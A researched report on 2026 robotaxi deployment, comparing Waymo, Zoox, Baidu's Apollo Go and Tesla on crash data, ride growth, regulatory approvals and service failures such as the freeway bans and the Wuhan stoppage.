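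Congestion is a stronger objection in Manhattan than in suburban Texas. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without passengers. Human ride-hailing drivers also drive without passengers, so replacing their trips might not add much traffic. But YipitData's study of Uber customers suggested that many Waymo rides were extra trips, which would add to traffic whether or not the cars were safe.

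Texas law assigns responsibility for a driverless car's traffic tickets but not for damages after a crash, which injured people have to pursue through ordinary claims and lawsuits. The state requires no more insurance for a driverless taxi than for any other vehicle of its type. An injured person may recover more from Alphabet than from a driver with little insurance and no savings, though proving that software was at fault could be expensive.

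Some opponents also dispute the safety record. A 2026 Johns Hopkins analysis, which Jefferson cites, found that data on driverless cars were limited and inconsistent across the industry. This criticism is fair for companies that publish no mileage, but weaker for Waymo. Opponents also point to a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph before the collision and that a human driver could not have done as well. Federal investigators opened an inquiry.

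### The case for letting them in

Supporters rely mainly on the crash data, which allow a rough estimate of what New York has forgone. Waymo's California cars each drive about 63,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 300 would drive about 19 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 70 injury crashes at Waymo's overall benchmark rate, and Waymo would have about 13. This assumes that New York is about as risky as Waymo's present cities and that every driverless mile replaces a human one. If both assumptions hold, the fleet would prevent fewer than 60 injury crashes a year. Extra trips and empty miles would reduce the benefit. Most of the safety benefit would come from much wider use, which a permanent ban would rule out.

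Disabled people have a more immediate reason to support the service. Jefferson quotes Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York as saying that some ride-hailing drivers refuse blind passengers who have service dogs. Driverless taxis avoid this problem, but they have no driver to help passengers to the door.

The two sides can agree about Waymo's crash rate and still disagree about the law, because better crash data do not protect drivers' incomes. A phased opening with money for retraining drivers and limits on fleet size would address more of these objections than another crash study, but it would also slow the service's growth.

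### Why federal law matters more to Zoox

Any car a company puts on the US market must meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover things like brakes, mirrors and airbags. Regulators wrote most of them assuming a human would drive. Waymo's current cars can comply because they have steering wheels and pedals. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds a boxy vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no manual controls, so the vehicle cannot comply.

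In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the agency's first for vehicles built in the United States. Zoox began offering free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco that year, but it needed a different exemption to charge for them. It applied for that one in August 2025 as well, asking to depart from parts of eight standards. According to NHTSA, the request covered up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. The agency approved it 11 months later, in July 2026, and the exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

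According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), the federal approval requires Zoox to report crashes and improper stops, publish maps of where its cars operate and keep all its remote staff in the United States. Zoox still needs state and local permission before it can charge fares in any city.

The exemption is little evidence of how well the software drives. NHTSA found that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived standards, but those standards concern equipment. Peter Kurdock, a lawyer for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that Zoox had made promises without data to support them, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). His objection is reasonable because outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Zoox as they can for Waymo.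 NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if serious problems appear, but that doesn't protect the public before then.

The limit of 2,500 cars a year did not hold Zoox back in 2026, when its whole fleet was 105 vehicles, about 4% of one year's allowance. Before July, the ban on charging fares was probably a stronger reason not to build more. The limit would matter if Amazon reached its eventual goal of producing 10,000 vehicles a year. Zoox was still preparing other markets in September 2026, when it started testing in Houston and San Diego, bringing its total to 12 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego*). Its first test vehicles there are ordinary Toyota SUVs carrying its sensors.

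Federal rules may soon be less of an obstacle to cars without manual controls. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and it expects its planned changes to make individual exemptions unnecessary in some cases. Tesla launched cars without steering wheels in Austin that September, as the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported.

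NHTSA also plans to write the first national standards for how automated systems drive, and its administrator expects to develop them by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. Until they take effect, no federal rule requires a company to show that its software drives as safely as a person.

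## California in 2026: slower growth while the evidence grew stronger

About two-thirds of Waymo's rides are in California, and growth there slowed in 2026. Weekly rides in the state rose by about 13,000 a month between September 2025 and April 2026. Over the next five months they rose by an average of about 5,000 a month, despite falling for most of the summer. Meanwhile the crash record kept improving, and in July the insurance institute published its independent count. If weak safety evidence had been holding Waymo back, rides should have grown faster in 2026.

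### Rides by quarter

Waymo must report its rides and mileage to the CPUC every quarter. The commission posts a public version in which Waymo has blacked out some fields as confidential, but the statewide totals are public. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, staff are still reviewing Waymo's confidentiality claims. The table combines figures from Hubbard and from Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which both use the commission's files.

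| Quarter | Rides in California (millions) | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 2.7 | 203,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 3.7 | 283,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 3.6 to 4.2 (estimate) | 283,000 to 330,000 |
| April to June 2026 | 4.2 | 324,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 4.08 | 310,000 |

The estimate for early 2026 assumes that weekly rides were somewhere between the previous quarter's average and April's peak.

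Growth slowed before anything went wrong on the freeways. *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026) reports that weekly rides in California rose by 14,800 in January, but the monthly gain had shrunk to 2,700 by spring. Weekly rides reached 330,400 in April, then fell to about 325,000 in May and 315,000 in June. They averaged 288,000 in July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September, which had a record total of 1,528,823 rides.

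September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, while Donnelly put annual growth at about 182% in September 2025. Growth also slowed in absolute terms, as Waymo added about 650,000 monthly rides in the year to September 2025 and 510,000 in the following year. Waymo was still far from running out of Californians who pay for rides. Uber and Lyft give 300 to 320 million rides a year in the state, so Waymo's record month was about 6% of their monthly average.

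### Why freeways and airports matter

Waymo began taking paying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, customers had to opt in through the app, which then determined whether a given trip would use a freeway.

The average ride in California is about four miles, so most rides don't need a freeway. For longer trips, freeway access can determine whether people order a Waymo at all. Downtown San Francisco is about 13 miles from the city's main airport. At the speeds recorded in the 2023 race across Phoenix, a trip of that length would take 16 minutes by freeway and 34 minutes on ordinary streets.

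The average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.25 in the third. The whole increase could have come from 3.5% of rides changing from average length to 13-mile airport trips. Hubbard thinks airport trips and a larger service area may both have contributed, because freeways were open to riders for only part of the quarter.

Driverless taxis need separate permission to serve airports. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) listed five California airports it could serve as of January: San Francisco, San Jose, Palo Alto, San Carlos and Santa Monica. Los Angeles International, the state's busiest, was not on the list.

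### Incidents since late 2025

| Date | What went wrong | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | After a software update, some cars drove past stopped school buses | Recall of 3,067 cars |
| December 20, 2025 | Cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut | Rides stopped until the next day |
| January 2026 | A car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica | Federal inquiry; rides in California kept growing |
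| April and May 2026 | Some cars drove onto flooded roads | Recall of about 3,800 cars; rides stopped in four southern cities |
| April and May 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times | No freeway rides for ten weeks |
| July 4, 2026 | Dozens of cars stalled after a fireworks show in San Francisco | Blocked streets for hours |
| November 2026 | Three cars entered a freeway construction zone and one tried to pass police | No freeway rides in any city |

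The Santa Monica collision is the only one of these that may not have involved a fault in the service. The car slowed to about 6 mph before hitting the child, but a careful driver might have been going slower outside a school to begin with.

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending more requests than staff could answer promptly, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

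Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area between noon and 11 p.m., though not all were at dark signals. That is about 145 an hour in one part of San Francisco, compared with a statewide average of 73 assisted stops an hour in the third quarter of 2026, when the fleet was larger. More than 96% of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, and staff or emergency workers had to move the rest. Remote assistance therefore needs few people on an average day but can still be the weakest part of the service when many cars need help at once. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

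**The first freeway pause**

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars handled planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving on May 19 and later recalled the software.

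The pause came just before a holiday weekend and meant that passengers could no longer take a freeway to San Francisco's airport (SFist, 2026). Waymo had also just suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded roads.

By June 29, every driverless car had new software that made it better at recognizing construction zones and slowed it down when it might be in one. Riders in Phoenix got freeway routes back on July 29 but had to join an interest list, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the Bay Area was to follow within days.

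On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people watched the fireworks from San Francisco's waterfront. As they left, Waymos blocked intersections and held some people up for over three hours, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the show's only parking area. Several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

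California had approved stricter rules for driverless cars that April. The rules let emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order would keep more cars from arriving but couldn't move one boxed in by traffic or with a dead battery.

**The second freeway pause.** On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police deliberately slow all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

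California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that day but still tests on freeways with safety drivers. Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision. The June recall was meant to fix both problems, so regulators have reason to ask for more than another software update.

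### How a safe fleet can fail all at once

Waymo's collision rate fell during the period of these incidents. The company reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The count includes any contact, however minor. Empty cars could account for part of the drop per mile, since they don't have to stop at the curb for passengers. But collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

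Most of the incidents since late 2025 injured nobody, so they hardly affect crash statistics. Waymo's cars can also fail at the same time, because they run the same software and call on the same remote staff. Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently, so one driver's confusion at an unlit traffic light doesn't spread across the city.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each is stuck for one hour in every 1,000. If they get stuck independently, an average of one car is stuck at any given time, and six or more are stuck less than 0.1% of the time. If they all get stuck in the same hour, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cars stop at once about every six weeks of continuous operation. The difference would matter a great deal to a city's fire department, but it can't be seen in an average failure rate.

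Shared faults also make the safety statistics less certain than they look. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are mostly independent. Seven cars entering a construction zone on the same day for the same reason provide less information than seven unrelated mistakes would.

Evidence about safety on freeways is especially limited. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 16 times in the April, May and November incidents. If none of those entries injured anyone, and if each were an independent test, the chance of an injury could still be as high as 17% per entry. Waymo's 271 million miles can't narrow that range much, because the published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The DMV could therefore accept everything in Waymo's crash record and still close freeways to its cars.

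### Why nearly half the miles were empty

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Miles with a passenger rose only from about 16.6 million to 17.3 million, while empty miles rose from about 11.6 million to 16.0 million, so about 85% of the added miles had no passenger.

This increase reversed a long decline in the share of miles driven without a passenger, which had fallen from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. The increase also put the share slightly above the 46% that *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* reports for roughly Waymo's first 1,000 days of commercial service.

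Empty miles rose by 38% in the quarter. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50%, so miles driven to pickups, the only other kind of empty miles, must have grown more slowly. Longer drives to reach customers were therefore not the main cause of the increase. Hubbard suggests three other causes: more cars than customers, preparation for new areas, and the freeway pause.

A surplus of cars fits the timing, since the fleet kept growing while rides fell in July and August. But cars without customers can park, so a surplus adds miles only if Waymo keeps the extra cars moving, perhaps because parking is scarce or because it wants them closer to where it expects the next request.

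Waymo could have added miles by preparing for new areas after mid-August, when California let it charge for rides in much more of the state. But much of this driving may not count toward the reported total. In 2022, Waymo corrected some earlier reports to the CPUC because they had included test miles. If it still excludes those miles, driving in the new areas would raise the total only when the cars were available to passengers.

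The freeway reopening may explain the rise in the empty share better than the closure alone. Riders had no freeway routes for 43 days of the second quarter and about 30 days of the third, yet the empty share was lower in the second. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on June 25, more than a month before passengers could ride on freeways, so some cars may have driven them empty in the meantime. About 230 cars, roughly a tenth of the California fleet, would account for the whole increase if each drove 600 empty miles a day throughout July. Empty freeway driving could therefore explain some of the rise, if Waymo included it in the reports.

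Mileage by month and neighborhood would help separate these causes. If Waymo had more cars than it needed, the empty miles would be in places it already served, and the empty share would have dropped in September, when rides jumped. Empty miles from preparation would appear in the new counties from mid-August, and those from freeway checks would appear mostly in July. The time each car waits between rides would also help, and the CPUC already requires companies to report it under its pilot permits. The public files do not show rides by neighborhood because Waymo keeps those figures confidential.

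A surplus of cars seems the most likely main cause, because it explains why rides fell while miles with no ride assigned rose. If so, the share of empty miles should fall again as rides recover, unless Waymo adds cars even faster.

### The August permit

Before August 2026, Waymo's California territory was the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mostly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On August 14, CPUC staff approved paid driverless rides in a much larger area. Waymo's reports now cover 18 counties, up from five, and 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. The additions include San Diego, Orange and Sacramento counties and the eastern side of San Francisco Bay. Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually, so the approved area is larger than the area where it gives rides.

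The approval also covered Waymo's new van, the Ojai. The van had started carrying passengers in June, but Waymo could not charge them, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) explained.

The DMV had approved the territory and the van on November 21, 2025. Waymo then took 68 days to apply to the CPUC, compared with eight or nine days for its two previous expansions. The commission's staff took another 198 days to approve the application, compared with 42 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. If they had taken 54 days again, Waymo would have had its permit in late March, nearly five months earlier.

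Opposition does not explain the longer review, because only San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee protested, while 29 organizations and individuals wrote in support. The transit agency cited the San Francisco power cut and worried that stalled cars would block its trolleys. Both said driverless cars would hurt the taxi business. Staff rejected the protests as attempts to reopen settled policy, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

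On May 1, staff asked their own questions about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks, and nobody protested its answers by the May 28 deadline, but approval took another 78 days. The approval letter gives no reason for the wait.

### Demand, reliability or permission

The slowdown early in the year is the hardest to explain. Freeways were open, and rides in Waymo's existing territory had grown by 40% in one quarter at the end of 2025, so neither freeway access nor the size of the territory had yet stopped growth. One likely cause is that Waymo was sending cars and staff elsewhere, since it opened service in several cities outside California in January and February. If so, growth in California slowed because Waymo chose to limit supply there.

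Waymo completed between 95% and 96% of the rides people requested in each quarter of 2025, which gives some support to the idea that demand was limited too. But this figure leaves out people who opened the app, saw a long wait or a high fare, and never requested a ride.

By July and August, lower demand for rides had replaced a shortage of cars as the main problem. Waymo must have had spare capacity over the summer, because weekly rides rose 24% in September, far more than the fleet could have grown in a month.

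Losing the freeways explains part of this. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* mentions riders who said they had switched to services such as Uber during the pause. But Waymo was already off the freeways throughout June, and rides then fell another 9% in July and August. Summer holidays and the bad publicity after July 4 may account for some of that further drop. The previous summer doesn't show the normal seasonal pattern, because protests in Los Angeles had cut ridership then.

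The late permit cannot have caused the fall, because Waymo lost no territory while it waited. It did limit growth, since Waymo had planned to open San Diego in mid-2026 but opened it in September. The permit may also make September's recovery look stronger than it was. Just over 100 of the new vans were in service in mid-August, and at 24 rides a day each, they would have given about 17,000 free rides a week. If Waymo had been reporting those rides separately, starting to charge for them would account for up to a quarter of September's increase.

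Reliability was probably the most important constraint from May onward, though it doesn't explain every lost ride. Reliability problems took Waymo's cars off the freeways twice, and the power cut was one reason to question Waymo about disruptions before letting it expand. In November, the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to use California's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones.

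## Baidu in Wuhan and Tesla in Austin: expansion without comparable crash evidence

By October 2025 Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week, half the number Waymo reached the following March. Baidu had published no crash data that outsiders could check. Tesla began carrying passengers without staff in the car in January 2026 and published its first driverless safety report nine months later, when its service was already growing quickly. If riders or officials needed public proof of safety before accepting driverless taxis, neither company should have been able to expand this much.

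### Apollo Go's growth in Wuhan

In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu China's first permits to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. The Wuhan permit allowed five cars to run during the day in a 13-square-kilometer part of a development zone. Two years later, the Wuhan service covered about 3,000 square kilometers, nearly four times the area Waymo served in Phoenix in early 2025.

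City governments in China decide where driverless cars may run, within national guidelines. Those guidelines, which the transport ministry issued in December 2023, let a taxi operate with no staff aboard if the city agrees and the company has at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Wuhan's government was eager to agree, and by the end of 2023 it had opened about 3,400 kilometers of road to automated cars, partly to support the local car industry.

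Baidu's quarterly results give the number of rides in all its cities. The totals for 2024 include some rides with a safety driver.

| Quarter | Apollo Go rides | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 826,000 | 64,000 |
| October to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 84,000 |
| April to June 2025 | 2.2 million | 169,000 |
| July to September 2025 | 3.1 million | 236,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 3.4 million | 259,000 |

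Baidu's Apollo Go gave more than 300,000 rides in its best week of December 2025. But official support did not make it grow unusually fast. Baidu took 38 months after its first driverless permits to reach 250,000 rides a week. Waymo reached the same number 20 months after the San Francisco vote of August 2023, or 54 months after it opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs.

### Cheap cars and cheap rides

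Baidu's current car, the RT6, cost 204,600 yuan, or about $28,000, when the company began deploying it in 2024. That is about a quarter of the estimated cost of Waymo's new van. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that cars in Wuhan averaged 20 rides a day at their peak. If both vehicles averaged that for five years, the purchase price would come to about $0.80 per ride for the RT6 and $3 for the van.

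Baidu also earns far less per ride. In July 2024 the state-run *Global Times* reported that a 10-kilometer trip with Apollo Go in Wuhan cost 4 to 16 yuan ($0.55 to $2.20), while the same trip with a human driver cost 18 to 30 yuan. Baidu was subsidizing those fares.

Chinese robotaxis cost less than Waymo's, but their price is not low relative to what they earn. Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor of Baidu, reported that in November 2025 its newest cars in Guangzhou averaged 23 rides and 299 yuan of revenue a day, or about $1.80 a ride. At that rate a car earns roughly $15,000 a year, so one as cheap as Baidu's would take nearly two years to bring in its purchase price in revenue. Waymo's van would take about one year, by the estimates used earlier.

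Pony.ai said this revenue covered the cost of running the cars in Guangzhou, including their depreciation, but the calculation leaves out research and head-office costs. Baidu has made a similar claim for Wuhan. Pony.ai also said it had cut the cost of its self-driving equipment by 70% from the previous generation. It had 1,159 cars at the end of 2025 and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

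### The taxi drivers' protests

In the summer of 2024 a Wuhan taxi company asked the city's transport authorities to restrict driverless cars. It said four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of lost income, and accused Apollo Go of taking work from people at the bottom of society. Other drivers complained online, and the dispute became national news.

Wuhan did not publicly limit the service, but Apollo Go's quarterly rides rose by only 22% between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, before doubling in the first half of 2025. Baidu had also planned to put 1,000 of its new cars in Wuhan by the end of 2024, but in May 2025 its whole fleet across 15 cities was only a little larger than that. Officials may have asked Baidu to slow down, or the cars may not have been ready, but neither the officials nor Baidu have said which.

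### The failure of March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic across Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out among moving cars. One passenger saw a message on the screen that help would arrive within five minutes. When no one had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee who blamed a network fault, and got out.

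Police found no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a system failure. The next day Baidu suspended the service throughout the city. The service returned to some outer districts in August. FintecDaily found that customers in one district could get rides, while those in another waited a long time without a car accepting their orders. By early September Baidu had not explained what had failed or what it had changed.

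The failure also delayed uninvolved companies. China stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months and resumed only in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). One of the permits that followed let the software company Momenta test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*).

Apollo Go kept operating elsewhere. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported that Apollo Go began road tests in London in late July, while Wuhan was still shut. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) reported that driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% from the second quarter to the third, and that Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai.

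These gains probably did not make up for Wuhan. According to 杨's summary, Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave no total number of rides, but its cars drove about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles), including tests. Baidu's cumulative totals for October 2025 and October 2026 imply an average of about 37 million kilometers a quarter over that year. Its cars were therefore driving slightly less than their recent average, after rides had tripled in 2025.

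Waymo's failure in San Francisco in December 2025 was similar, but the company restored service the next day and published an explanation. Waymo's crash record may have made officials more patient, but knowing the cause may have done so too. The dispute wasn't about injuries in either city.

### Why nobody can calculate a Chinese crash rate

Baidu has driven enough to learn how its cars compare with human drivers. FintecDaily reports that Baidu had driven more than 240 million driverless kilometers (about 149 million miles) as of its second-quarter results. That is over half of Waymo's total, and about ten times the mileage that a fleet with no serious injuries would need to show a statistically significant reduction from Waymo's human benchmark.

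To compare the cars' safety with that of human drivers, an outsider would need to know how many injury crashes the cars had in each city, how far they drove there without staff aboard, and how often human drivers crash on the same roads. China has no equivalent of the public list of individual crashes reported under the US Standing General Order. Companies answer to local authorities, which do not publish a full record. The public mostly learns about crashes from bystanders' videos and the press, as when an Apollo Go car with a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025.

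Baidu publishes isolated safety figures. In 2024 it said its cars had insurance claims one-fourteenth as often as human drivers, but it did not give the number of claims. In late 2025 it told CNBC that its cars averaged one airbag deployment every 10.1 million kilometers (6.3 million miles) and had caused no major accident with injuries or deaths.

Baidu's airbag figure may not be comparable to Waymo's, although it sounds better. The reduction Waymo reports implies that its cars are in a crash that sets off an airbag about once every 3.5 million miles. Waymo counts airbags in any vehicle involved, and Baidu did not say whether it does the same. If Baidu counts only airbags in its own cars, it misses every crash in which only another vehicle's airbag went off.

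The crash rate for human drivers in China is also uncertain. The World Health Organization estimated that about 256,000 people died on the country's roads in 2016, more than four times the official count of 58,000. If official records miss that many deaths, they probably miss an even larger share of minor injuries. Researchers would have to collect their own data on crashes by human drivers in Wuhan to make a comparison like Waymo's.

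Residents of Wuhan, and the cities abroad now deciding whether to admit Apollo Go, still have little evidence of its safety beyond Baidu's own claims. Officials may have seen data that the public has not, and none of this suggests that Baidu's cars are dangerous.

### How Tesla's service grew

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, for invited riders. Each car had a safety driver, whom Tesla calls a safety monitor, usually in the front passenger seat. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, from only a few cars. In July, the Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked why Tesla still had dozens of vehicles instead of hundreds. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that a few vehicles can cover many miles and that growth was in the early part of an exponential, according to Live in the Future.

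Driverless mileage then grew very quickly. The table combines figures from Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026), Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026), Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

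| Date in 2026 | Tesla's total driverless miles | Average per week since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | 0 | |
| July 22 | 380,000 | 15,000 |
| September 3 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| September 30 | nearly 2 million | 250,000 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
| December 2 | 10 million, perhaps including supervised miles | up to 1.1 million |

In October Elon Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Waymo's figure was its weekly average for the spring. Across all its cities, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, about a seventh of Waymo's spring average of 3.9 million.

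Tesla's rides have to be estimated from its mileage. At Waymo's California average of 8.2 miles per ride, 558,000 miles a week would be about 68,000 rides. If all of the 10 million miles announced in December were driverless, Tesla would have averaged about 130,000 rides a week since mid-October. Either figure would put Tesla roughly where Waymo was in the summer of 2024. These estimates are rough because Tesla's trips may be shorter than Waymo's, or its cars may be empty more often.

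The number of cars is uncertain too. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) bases its count of Tesla's new two-seat robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, on state records from late November. Tesla had registered 285 of them in a single day, but riders had spotted only 518 on the road. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles of both models, which may include some with safety drivers. Tesla therefore probably had between 500 and 1,300 driverless cars in service at the start of December.

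Tesla's Cybercabs were then carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and were due in Miami on December 10. DoNews counts seven cities in Texas, Florida and California with driverless mileage by mid-October. California's inclusion is surprising because Tesla has no permit to offer paid driverless rides there.

These results fall well short of what Tesla had predicted.

| Tesla's prediction | What happened |
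|---|---|
| 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| July 2025: ride-hailing for half the US population by the end of the year | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars |
| October 2025: no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | First cars without them on January 22, 2026 |
| Early 2026: seven new areas during the year | At most six by mid-October |

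The last prediction comes from Fortune (2026). Tesla came closer to it than to the others, and its recent growth makes its forecasts look less far-fetched than they did a year ago.

Tesla's start in Austin was slow most likely because the company did not yet trust its software without a person in the car. It had enough cars, having built more than 1.6 million vehicles in 2025, and could have added hundreds of Model Ys to its Austin fleet within days. Texas law did not stand in the way either, and did not require crash data. Tesla's experience suggests that cheap cars are of little use until the software is ready, although Musk had said that Waymo's problem was expensive cars.

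### Tesla's crash reports

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) is based on Tesla's reports to NHTSA. At the time, Tesla had redacted its account of what happened in all 14 crashes. Federal rules let companies withhold these accounts as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026), but Waymo, Zoox and two other companies described their crashes in detail, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Tesla also took five months to add to a July 2025 report that someone had gone to the hospital.

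Tesla later released more detail. *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, published by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, covers 17 crashes through March 2026, all with safety drivers aboard. It classifies six as minor contacts for which the automation was at least partly to blame.

Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 crashes through September 2026, 24 of them in driverless cars. The driverless cars had about three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Mileage was rising even faster, so the increase alone does not mean that the cars were getting worse. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes two crashes in which human drivers hit stationary Teslas.

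Tesla's 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles come to about 12 per million. Waymo reported six collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, using a broader count that includes trivial contact. Tesla's rate therefore looks at least twice as high, although the roads differ and 24 crashes is a small sample.

Tesla's remote staff also sometimes drive the cars, which Waymo's do not. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported five crashes that happened while an employee was driving the car remotely, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had first stopped or been unable to continue. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes remote driving at the time of a crash. Humans therefore drive some of Tesla's driverless miles, and the company does not say how many.

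### Estimates of Tesla's crash rate

The most widely repeated estimate for Tesla's Austin robotaxis is one crash every 57,000 miles. It dates from early 2026, when nearly all the cars had safety drivers. Journalists have compared this rate with several estimates for human drivers, and the result depends almost entirely on which estimate they used.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate as a multiple |
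|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 8.8 |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's own benchmark | 229,000 | 4.0 |
| Police reports plus an estimate of unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Every contact, ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco | 15,400 | 0.3 |

EVXL uses the first benchmark, TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* uses the second, and Electrek uses the third, which is the University of Michigan figure discussed earlier. The first benchmark is too harsh on Tesla because few minor bumps reach police records, while the third is too generous because it counts contacts so slight that Tesla would not have to report them.

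The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla did not regularly publish figures for the service then, so journalists had to estimate how far the cars had driven by the date of the latest crash. Electrek (2026) raises the same problem with January, when only one crash was reported but an ice storm had closed the service for several days. The estimated crash rates may also understate how often the software would crash on its own, because the safety drivers could have prevented other crashes. The estimates were reason enough to doubt Tesla's claims, but they could not establish whether its cars were worse than human drivers.

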